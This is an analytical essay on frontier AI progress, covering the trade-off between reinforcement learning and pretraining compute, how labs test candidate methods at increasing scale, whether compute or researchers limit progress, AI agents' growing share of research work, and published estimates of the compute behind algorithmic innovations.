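Reinforcement learning at first gave large gains for little added compute because it started from such a small amount. In October 2025 Toby Ord estimated what would happen once that amount was no longer small, mostly using two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Both show scores on the AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students. One plots them against reinforcement learning compute, and the other against inference compute, which is the compute a model uses to answer a question. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord judged that each covered about a hundredfold range.

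Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning was roughly half as steep on a logarithmic axis, so the same gain took about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Multiplying reinforcement learning compute by R therefore raises the score about as much as multiplying inference compute by the square root of R. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute matches about a threefold increase in the length of the model's reasoning, and a 10,000-fold increase matches a hundredfold one. A later OpenAI chart for o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

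Ord then compared this with pretraining. Earlier research had suggested that a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, about one GPT generation, improves a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. By the square-root rule, the same gain from reinforcement learning would take a million-fold (1,000 squared) increase in reinforcement learning compute.

Even at such a poor exchange rate, scaling up reinforcement learning can still be worthwhile when it uses a tiny share of total training compute. If reinforcement learning uses a fraction r of the pretraining compute, scaling it up tenfold multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r).

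| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute from scaling it tenfold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |

In Ord's illustration, o1 sits near the first row and o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's figures, o3 is 6.5 points above o1. If Ord's shares are about right, OpenAI gained those points with roughly 9% more training compute, whereas the 10-point gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 took a far larger pretraining run. This difference explains OpenAI's choice better than any claim that pretraining had failed.

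Labs could scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to total training compute only while it was a small share of that total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs were increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it grows from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in eight months. A chart xAI presented in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached parity. Ord expected that after one more tenfold increase, reinforcement learning would make up almost all training compute, so a further millionfold increase would multiply the total by nearly a million.

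He also argued that most of the gain had always come from longer answers rather than better reasoning. In his example, the reasoning model did better than its base model with answers of the same length, but most of its advantage came from making good use of answers about 30 times as long. At the slope of the o1 chart, 30 times as much reasoning adds about 44 percentage points. The lab pays for training once, but it or its customers pay for longer answers every time they use the model. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in the table of OpenAI's models also combine the effects of reinforcement learning and longer answers, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

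Few replies disputed this arithmetic. Most objections were to Ord's broader conclusion that, with pretraining also stalled, inference was the only thing left to scale. One was that GPT-4.5 had scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, so pretraining was still producing large gains and OpenAI had merely found a better use for its next dollar. Ord answered that he had no reason to think the scaling laws had broken, but that the practical gains from each tenfold increase in compute had shrunk. He also asked why OpenAI had not turned GPT-4.5 into a reasoning model if it was a success.

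Others replied that GPT-4.5 was a weak test. Some of the models people compared it with had used several times GPT-4's compute, so GPT-4.5's compute advantage over them may have been closer to threefold. A threefold increase is weak evidence about the hundredfold increase that new data centres would allow by about 2030. They answered Ord's question by saying that OpenAI lacked enough machines that could run long reasoning on a model that large.

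Ord's exchange rate comes only from one company's charts of one maths exam, and it describes a fixed method, whereas labs keep improving theirs. The low shares that Kourabi and Patel report for Google and Qwen also suggest that some labs still had plenty of room to scale reinforcement learning with little extra total compute after OpenAI had used up most of its own.

Progress did not slow over the following year. The best score on Epoch AI's public index was about 154 in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is a rate of about 14 points a year, the same as in the first year of reasoning models. Ord's estimate could still be right, because by then the labs were no longer relying on reinforcement learning alone.

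### The return to larger base models

By January 2026 Kourabi and Patel were writing that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking skills, and offered it to about 50 partner organisations. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported that Greg Brockman was describing OpenAI's Spud as "a new pre-train", and treated both models as tests of how much improvement was left in making models bigger. Prices also suggested that the models were larger, as Anthropic charged partners five times as much per token for Mythos as for Claude Opus 4.7.

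OpenAI launched Spud as GPT-5.5 later that month, six weeks after GPT-5.4, as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Just Got a Massive Upgrade* reports. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, against 75.1% for GPT-5.4. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, judged that it had brought OpenAI back to the frontier after about six months in which its coding models had not been among the best.

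GPT-5.5 also provides a nearly direct answer to Ord's question about GPT-4.5. The two models' base models were about equally good, as measured by log-perplexity on OpenAI's code. GPT-4.5, without reasoning training, scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, while GPT-5.5 Pro, with reasoning training, scored about 162 on Epoch AI's version. The two versions differ, OpenAI's training methods had improved over 14 months, and the Pro model uses extra compute on each answer. But the gap of about 25 points is too large for the difference between the indexes to explain, and it is similar to the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. This suggests that GPT-4.5 fell short as a product because OpenAI had not yet been able to add reasoning training, not because its base model was weak.

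A lab with good reinforcement learning has a further reason to want a better base model. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* cites open-source work in which reinforcement learning worked much better on models with more pretraining compute. Pachocki similarly describes post-training as drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created. If that is right, each stage makes the other more valuable, and each dollar OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning in 2025 raised the return on its next base model.

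### How Epoch AI's prediction fared

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would soon return to larger training runs after GPT-5. It reasoned that post-training compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months, and that once it matched pretraining compute, scaling it would cost as much as scaling the whole training run. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

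The return came quickly, with a new OpenAI base model about half a year after the prediction. It is harder to tell whether GPT-6 used more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI has published loss figures for its recent models but no compute figures. GPT-6.2's loss is far below GPT-4.5's, which could be the result of a much larger run or of better data and methods. The prediction is probably right about GPT-6, though outsiders can't confirm it.

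Epoch AI also expected training compute in general to return to its earlier growth rate, but the evidence so far is against this. The largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, they would have reached roughly 6 × 10^27 by September 2026. The largest run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Josh You had told Transformer that he did not expect a run of 10^27 before 2027, so a return to the earlier trend was never likely within a year.

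Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that some 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier were trained on less than 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is less than half of what GPT-4.5 probably used more than a year earlier. Mythos may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, but Anthropic has not said. Amodei had written that labs typically put the savings from compute multipliers into more training, but Anthropic seems to have kept a good part of them, at least in single training runs.

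When the largest base models disappointed, OpenAI first responded by scaling reinforcement learning, which it was already using. The o1 charts had shown a steady gain for each tenfold increase in compute, the same kind of gain that had made pretraining a safe way to spend money. OpenAI could keep scaling without betting on an untested architecture, and it returned to pretraining when its chips and methods allowed.

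The episode therefore only partly supports the view that frontier labs turn to untried methods as returns on scaling drop. OpenAI did develop a new training method before most of its rivals, but it had begun that work before the disappointment with Orion became public, and the disappointment mainly changed how much compute the method received. Repeating the move would take far more compute, because a lab that already uses as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining has to multiply its total training compute by 5.5 to scale reinforcement learning another tenfold. A future slowdown would therefore give such a lab a stronger reason to test methods it has never run at scale.

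## How frontier labs store and test alternative methods

A lab looking for alternatives to scaling usually has plenty of candidates already. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that many researchers keep long lists of ideas they would like to try. He said the hard part was choosing which ideas deserved more compute, rather than coming up with them, because the choice had to be made before anyone knew how they would behave in a large model.

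### From the list to the flagship run

Douglas described the work as a cycle of having an idea, trying it at several sizes and working out what went wrong, with the last step taking much more of the time than outsiders expect. The researcher normally starts by training a small model twice, once with the change and once without it. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison in larger models, fits a curve through the results and extends it to the size of the planned flagship run, much as OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from far smaller models. According to Epoch AI, the experimental runs that prepare for the final one are often called derisking runs. They matter because a change that helps by itself can do harm when combined with the rest of the lab's recipe. The lab then either adds the method to the flagship run or puts it back on the list.

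Extrapolating from small models to large ones is the weak point. Douglas said that the trend has held very well for some architectures and changes but not for others, and that some changes that help small models hurt large ones.

For example, suppose that under a lab's established recipe, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks with training compute with an exponent of 0.155, as in the Hoffmann fit. A new method makes the gap 5% smaller in the first test, but its exponent is only 0.145. The method's compute multiplier then falls as the runs grow.

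| Size of run, relative to the first test | Compute multiplier of the new method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 |

In the first test, the method looks better than the multipliers of about 1.2 that Amodei said labs often find. At about 170 times the size of that test it stops helping, and in larger runs it wastes compute. A researcher who compared only the first two sizes would have to notice that a 5% advantage had shrunk to 2.8%, a change that ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. Labs can also make the opposite mistake and drop a method early because it looks useless in a small test, when it would have helped in large models.

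Every pretraining team has to split its compute between research runs and scaling up its best recipe. A team that spends years improving efficiency at small sizes may settle on methods that stop scaling, and will learn this only when it trains something large. Douglas gave this risk as a reason to keep training big models.

Testing in stages saves a lot of compute. Suppose a lab tries 1,000 ideas at 0.01% of the flagship run's compute, the best 100 at 0.1%, the best 10 at 1% and the best one at 10%. Each stage uses a tenth of the flagship run's compute, so the whole sequence uses 40%. Testing all 1,000 ideas at 1% would use ten times the flagship run's compute. However, the lab rejects 900 ideas based only on results from very small models. The sequence also doesn't test combinations of ideas, and the ten that reach the 1% stage make 45 possible pairs.

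### How many large tests a lab can afford

Forecasters who argue about the pace of AI progress have a simple way to count a lab's large tests. They define a near-frontier experiment as one that uses 1% as much compute as the main training run. The number a lab can afford is then

E = 100 · C_total / C_run

where C_total is the lab's total research compute over some period and C_run is the compute for its main run. If both grow at the same rate, E stays the same however much compute the lab buys.

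Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 by assuming that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (Nvidia's main AI chip at the time) for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, twice the round figure Epoch AI used to illustrate pretraining costs. A test using 1% of that compute would cost roughly $4 million. The table compares such costs with OpenAI's research compute budget for 2024 and its projected budget for 2025.

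| Case | Research compute | Cost of main run | Affordable tests at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5 billion | $400 million | 1,250 |
| 2025, main run costs five times as much | $9 billion | $2 billion | 450 |
| 2025, main run costs the same | $9 billion | $400 million | 2,250 |
| 2025, main run costs half as much | $9 billion | $200 million | 4,500 |

If OpenAI had kept scaling its main run fivefold a year, it would have had nearly twice the previous year's budget but only about a third as many large tests. With the run's cost unchanged, it could have afforded 80% more tests than the year before. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, so the last two rows are probably closer to what happened. The last row slightly overstates the lab's gain, because its tests cost only $2 million each and reveal less about a future model the size of GPT-4.5.

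These counts are upper limits, because OpenAI doesn't spend its whole research budget on tests. The 2024 budget comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and $2 billion of it depends on Epoch AI's guess about how OpenAI spread its costs over several years. These details affect the comparison between rows much less than they affect the totals.

The same arithmetic suggests that a lab can go back to larger runs and still test more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites Greg Brockman's testimony that OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. If research gets the same share as in 2025, a little over half, its budget would be about $28 billion. That would pay for 1,400 tests that each cost 1% of a $2 billion run, slightly more than OpenAI could afford in 2024 at 1% of a run that cost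 a fifth as much.

This fits gw's explanation of the 2026 acceleration, in which OpenAI combined two years of accumulated research in one model. While run sizes stalled and budgets grew, OpenAI could have tested far more of its backlog than usual, and the gains would have appeared in the next large base model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it spent the extra compute that way.

### Whether the backlog holds the right methods

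Running more tests helps only if the list contains methods worth testing. The debate on compute overhang gives one reason to doubt that it does. The worry is that if governments capped the size of training runs, labs would keep accumulating chips and better algorithms, and AI would leap ahead once the cap ended. Some people reply that a cap would have little effect on algorithms, because labs already look for improvements as hard as they can.

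Their opponents answer that researchers who plan for a run twice as large as the last one will find different improvements from researchers who expect no increase. While compute is growing, a lab has to reject any method that stops helping at larger sizes. Once growth ends, the lab can use such methods, and the easiest gains should be among those it rejected or never recorded. For example, a lab that expects its runs to grow a thousandfold should drop the made-up method above, but a lab whose runs will stay the size of the first test should adopt it and save more than a quarter of its compute.

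Because of how labs select methods, a backlog built up during years of growth is probably partly the wrong list for a lab that can no longer scale. Such a lab would need to reconsider methods it had rejected.

The same people make a bolder claim, that a fixed compute budget would push researchers towards fundamentally more efficient methods that would also scale better. They point to RWKV, an architecture that large labs seemed to ignore even though it takes less compute to run than the transformer, the standard design for language models. They also ask why labs moved so gradually to less precise arithmetic, which saves compute. They think lab researchers get paid for modest improvements that will probably work, so few of them pursue riskier ideas that could bring huge gains.

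Frontier labs would probably be looking for any method that cuts compute enormously, because the savings are worth the most to a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one run. Such a method would also take little compute to test, as its advocates say, so universities and small companies could find it too. Part of the delay in adopting low-precision methods came from chips that didn't support low-precision arithmetic.

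Anthropic made progress in 2026 without much larger runs, but it has not said whether the methods behind that progress were old or new. Some could have been on the company's list for years, and others could be new ones that suited runs of a steady size.

### Whether compute or researchers limit progress

If a lab has the chips for 2,250 large tests but only enough staff to design 500, a shortage of staff is holding up most of its backlog. Forecasts of what happens when AI systems can do research depend heavily on how far staff, rather than compute, limits labs. In 2025, a thought experiment about "slow corporations" became a focus of the dispute over this question. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

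| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 800 of median quality | 4,000, similar to today's | 200,000, as good as the world's best 100 |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

Most people expect that the slow company would achieve far less than the normal one. Proponents argue that if removing labour does so much damage when compute stays the same, adding labour should help a great deal, and the automated company should progress much faster. Anyone who denies this has to believe that today's labs happen to be right at the point where extra labour stops being useful. Proponents add that research compute has grown about ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started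 the deep learning boom, without either compute or labour becoming useless.

One reply is that the slow company fails for reasons that have little to do with labour in general. It has 625,000 chips per researcher but only one week, too short for an ordinary pretraining run. Today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. A company that had always had few researchers and enormous compute would have automated its searches over training settings long ago and learned to finish a large run in a day. It would still be slower than a normal company, but nobody knows by how much.

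Another reply uses the count of near-frontier experiments. Although compute grew ten-million-fold, the largest runs grew too, so E has probably stayed level or even fallen. The history since AlexNet therefore doesn't show what happens when labour grows enormously and the number of large tests does not. Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other:

P = (½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

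P is the pace of progress, L is research labour and E is the number of near-frontier experiments, all relative to today. A negative ρ means that the scarcer input eventually limits progress. If E stays fixed, the formula gives these results.

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 times today's | 5.7 times today's |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times today's | 32 times today's |

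A defender of this model conceded that the historical record implies a ρ above −0.2 if the second input is total compute, but he thought −0.4 was roughly realistic if it is near-frontier experiments. The two values give similar results for a tenfold increase in labour, so the choice between them matters mostly for much larger increases.

Proponents of the slow-corporations argument also pointed out that a lab can choose to train smaller models. If it plans a main run of 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^28, it can run a thousand times as many tests, each using 1% of the main run's compute. By their estimate, it gives up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which a much faster research programme could recover. But tests on small models may not show whether some methods work. Researchers probably couldn't have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's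 2019 language model, because those models weren't capable enough to learn to reason.

Estimates suggest that compute and labour both matter now. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it asked researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If the two losses would be equally harmful, and progress depends on the two inputs multiplied together with fixed exponents, then compute has an exponent about 1.4 times that of headcount. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that research overall would go twice as fast if researchers became about 3.5 times as productive, which implies an exponent of about 0.55 for labour. Both figures rest on rough guesses about hypothetical situations.

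Extra labour should help most with small early tests, and extra compute with large late ones, because labour and compute probably limit testing at different stages. A test at 0.01% of a $400 million run costs $40,000 in compute and one at 1% costs $4 million, while a researcher may need similar time to design and interpret either.

### AI agents that run experiments

AI agents that can write code and work through long tasks on their own are now adding a lot of this kind of labour. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, which is much less than a single $4 million test costs. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, which over a working year is more than the cost of such a test.

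OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 35% of attempts at launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents have also cut some work on testing experimental tools from several days to one day, but remain weak at planning experiments and at research judgment.

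The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's supply of compute was rising over the same period, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the agents. OpenAI expects compute to become a tighter constraint as other obstacles shrink.

Agents have contributed much less to choosing among the ideas on the list. OpenAI staff attributed the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly to people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. In pretraining, though, researchers had developed some solutions jointly with the company's agent, Codex, and one said it had suggested important ideas. Another still thought he was the better judge of which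 ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure how long that would last.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a direct test of this kind of judgment. A team led from Princeton gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of credits and compute, and six days to work. The original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. They found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents had quickly abandoned these based on low-quality or synthetic data. Both runs left more than half of the budget for AI use unspent. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Still, dropping good ideas after poor small tests would undermine a lab's backlog of methods, and cheaper experiments would only let an agent do it more often.

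Measurements of how much faster whole labs now do research differ. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate of AI's share as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. METR also warned that its index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

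*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, thought they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. The staff's figure is still compatible with the modest company-wide one, because with ρ at −0.4 and a fixed number of large tests, the formula gives about 2.6 times the pace for 12 times the labour.

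METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but growth in experiment compute may still have contributed. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's compute spending was due to rise from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $6 billion in the second. Much of that would have gone to serving customers, but any increase in the part spent on research would have paid for more tests if run sizes grew more slowly. METR saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute would hold Anthropic back over the following year, though it was not confident about this.

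Google, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development, according to Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026). Another Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), says the assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior staff. People were still essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training problems. Google's internal capability index, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and compute.

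Google's results are closer to Anthropic's than the headlines suggest. Google's index rose about 1.3 times as fast as before, a difference that was not statistically significant but matches the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. Agents may also have helped Google with parts of the work without yet speeding up the whole, as one would expect if large tests and human judgment limit the overall speed.

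### What secrecy hides

No frontier lab publishes its list of ideas, the number of tests it runs, the compute it gives each test or the methods it has rejected, so outsiders can't tell untried methods from rejected ones. Estimates of E also depend on leaked budgets and guesses about the size of recent runs, so they show the direction of a change more reliably than the number of tests.

METR saw more than any other outsider has reported seeing. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which included past gains in algorithmic efficiency, forecasts for a future model and records of which staff had contributed to progress. Anthropic could redact anything, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can read METR's conclusion about experiment compute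 but can't check it.

Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic also said that people had made the advances behind Mythos's gains without significant help from AI, but it gave the details only to external reviewers.

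Official disclosures can also mislead by omission. METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration in AI development.

Secrecy has probably increased the testing needed to work through the backlog of alternative methods. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) that commercial pressure now keeps labs from sharing some research as openly as they once did. When labs also keep their failures private, each has to run its own tests to discover that a promising method stops working at scale.

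## How much compute it takes to find a method that works at scale

Labs keep their backlogs private, but many of the methods in today's models come from published papers. These papers usually describe their experiments in enough detail for outsiders to estimate the compute used and check how often a small lab could have found a method that a large lab needed.

### The compute behind 36 published methods

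Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made these estimates for 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including comparison runs. His figures fall into the following groups.

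| Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Innovations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 9 | ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory over many chips |
| Below 10^20 | 5 | The Transformer |
| 10^20 to 10^21 | 4 | FlashAttention, a faster way to run the Transformer's main operation |
| 10^21 to 10^22 | 6 | GPipe, which splits a model's layers between chips |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | 5 | Meta's scaling-law experiments for Llama 3 |
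| Above 10^23 | 7 | Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling laws |

Large runs typically reach around 40% of a chip's peak speed, according to figures collected in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum post about training efficiency. At that speed, and at $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, 10^21 FLOP costs about $1,000 to $2,000 today, and 10^23 FLOP costs $100,000 to $200,000. Half of the 36 methods therefore came from experiments whose compute would now cost about $2,000 or less. The paper that used the most compute used about 1% as much as Llama 3's largest model.

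Some methods that took little total compute still needed a lot of hardware at once. Most of the nine in the first row do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can test them with a few training steps, but five of the nine ran on more hardware than eight H100s provide. A university might easily afford an hour on such a cluster but have no way to get access to it.

Barnett wanted to know whether legal limits on compute would slow research. He calculated that about half of the innovations would have been possible if nobody could use more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or if nobody could own more than eight H100s. He concluded that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow progress dramatically.

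In his catalogue, universities introduced six of the 18 methods that used less than 10^21 FLOP and only one of the 18 that used more. This fits the view that compute-limited groups explore new methods, as long as testing them takes little compute. But companies introduced the other 12 methods that used less than 10^21 FLOP, and universities had enough compute to find most of them, so compute can't be the only reason companies lead.

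The FLOP used to find a new method also grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding the nine methods that used almost no compute. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of finding a method roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median method in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, or $1 million to $2 million at today's prices. The compute used in frontier training runs had been growing faster, at about fivefold a year, so finding a new method took less and less compute relative to training the models that would use it. Some of the growth in FLOP per method may reflect what researchers had available rather than what they needed, since groups with more hardware tended to use more FLOP.

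Barnett's figures understate the compute needed to find a method. He counts only the experiments that researchers reported, which leaves out failures and early trials. If a lab tries ten ideas for each success, and each idea takes similar compute, it uses ten times what the table shows. He also leaves out later work that tested whether a method held up in larger models. For example, he estimates that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling laws took 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, but training Chinchilla, the model that confirmed the result, took almost six times that.

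The sample excludes closed models and post-training methods. It is further skewed because companies tend to cite their own work. For example, DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3. The figures also don't show the minimum compute that each discovery required, because researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller tests and stopped bad ones sooner.

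### Methods that help more at larger scale

Counting methods gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor change to the tokenizer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each change contributed. Several of them also worked on *Meek Models*. They started from an earlier estimate, produced with Epoch AI's help, that better algorithms had made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

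In one study, researchers took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Undoing most improvements multiplied the compute needed by between 1 and 2. The multiplier was 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word order and 1.17 for a newer activation function. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes predicted a combined gain of 3.43, but when the researchers undid all four at once, the gain was only 1.33. They attribute this to modern components suiting one another, so that swapping a single old part into a new model does more damage than the old part did in its original setting. A lab that tests candidate methods one at a time could overestimate their total gain in the same way.

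They then compared whole designs at a range of sizes. The leading design before the Transformer was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. As compute grew, the gap between the loss and its floor shrank faster for the Transformer, with an exponent of 0.093, than for the LSTM, with an exponent of 0.067. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent method, meaning its compute multiplier grows with the size of the run.

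They found one other large change that depended on scale, Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow at similar rates. The study's fitted formulas give these multipliers.

| Compute used with the older method (FLOP) | Transformer instead of LSTM | Hoffmann's balance instead of Kaplan's |
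|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 26 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 94 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 340 | 3.4 |

The last row means that a Transformer trained with about 3 × 10^19 FLOP should match an LSTM trained with 10^22.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute level Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, the two changes together give a multiplier of about 1,300. Everything else they considered gives 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the multipliers compound, they calculate shares on a logarithmic scale, where the two changes account for 88% of the progress. An earlier version of the analysis gave 91% at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the level it used for the 2025 frontier. Both levels are far below the largest training runs of those years, since GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

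The totals are much less certain than the conclusion that two changes dominate. The experiments stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure comes from extrapolating the curves by five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still matched the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be between 485 and 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress throughout that range.

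The post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that the researchers tested only 6 of the more than 40 innovations the field has produced. It points to newer ones such as Muon, an optimizer (the rule that updates a model's parameters during training), which it credits with a multiplier of about 2. One of the researchers replied that the study covers only the period up to early 2023 and that later innovations matter too. Even so, many multipliers of 2 or less would not quickly add up to the Transformer's. The post was answering *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay that allows for several untested methods and still estimates that all other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 probably total less than tenfold.

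There may be more than two scale-dependent methods. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, as doubling efficiency at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which the gain kept growing with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

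This growth makes it harder to tell how quickly labs are improving their methods. If a lab had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only made its models larger, its training efficiency measured against an LSTM would have kept rising every year, although the lab had found nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of growing mixture-of-experts models gains about 63% a year in training efficiency against LSTMs and nothing against ordinary Transformers. A rising efficiency figure is therefore poor evidence that frontier labs are working through their backlogs successfully.

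Scale-dependent methods are most useful to frontier labs. The study suggests that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold since 2012, less than chips improved over ten years. Forethought used the study's earlier figures to make a similar comparison for 2017 to 2025, and found a 21,400-fold gain with growing compute and a 155-fold gain with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. But a small lab could still discover a method that is most useful to the largest labs.

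### Discovering a method and proving its worth

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts well-known methods into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. From published results, it estimates multipliers of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, both of which it classes as compute-dependent. Its estimates for two compute-independent methods, layer normalization and rotary position embeddings, are about 1.7 each.

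They then tested several methods by training small models based on GPT-2. A multiplier below 1 means that the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Category | Multiplier at 50 million parameters | Multiplier at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
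| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods improved with size, as the researchers expected, but neither beat the ordinary model. More surprisingly, the methods that were supposed to help equally at any scale lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size. The two sizes are close together, and every run stopped after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 training steps in a full run. Within those limits, the experiment is better evidence that small tests can overstate a method's benefit than that they can miss a method that works at scale.

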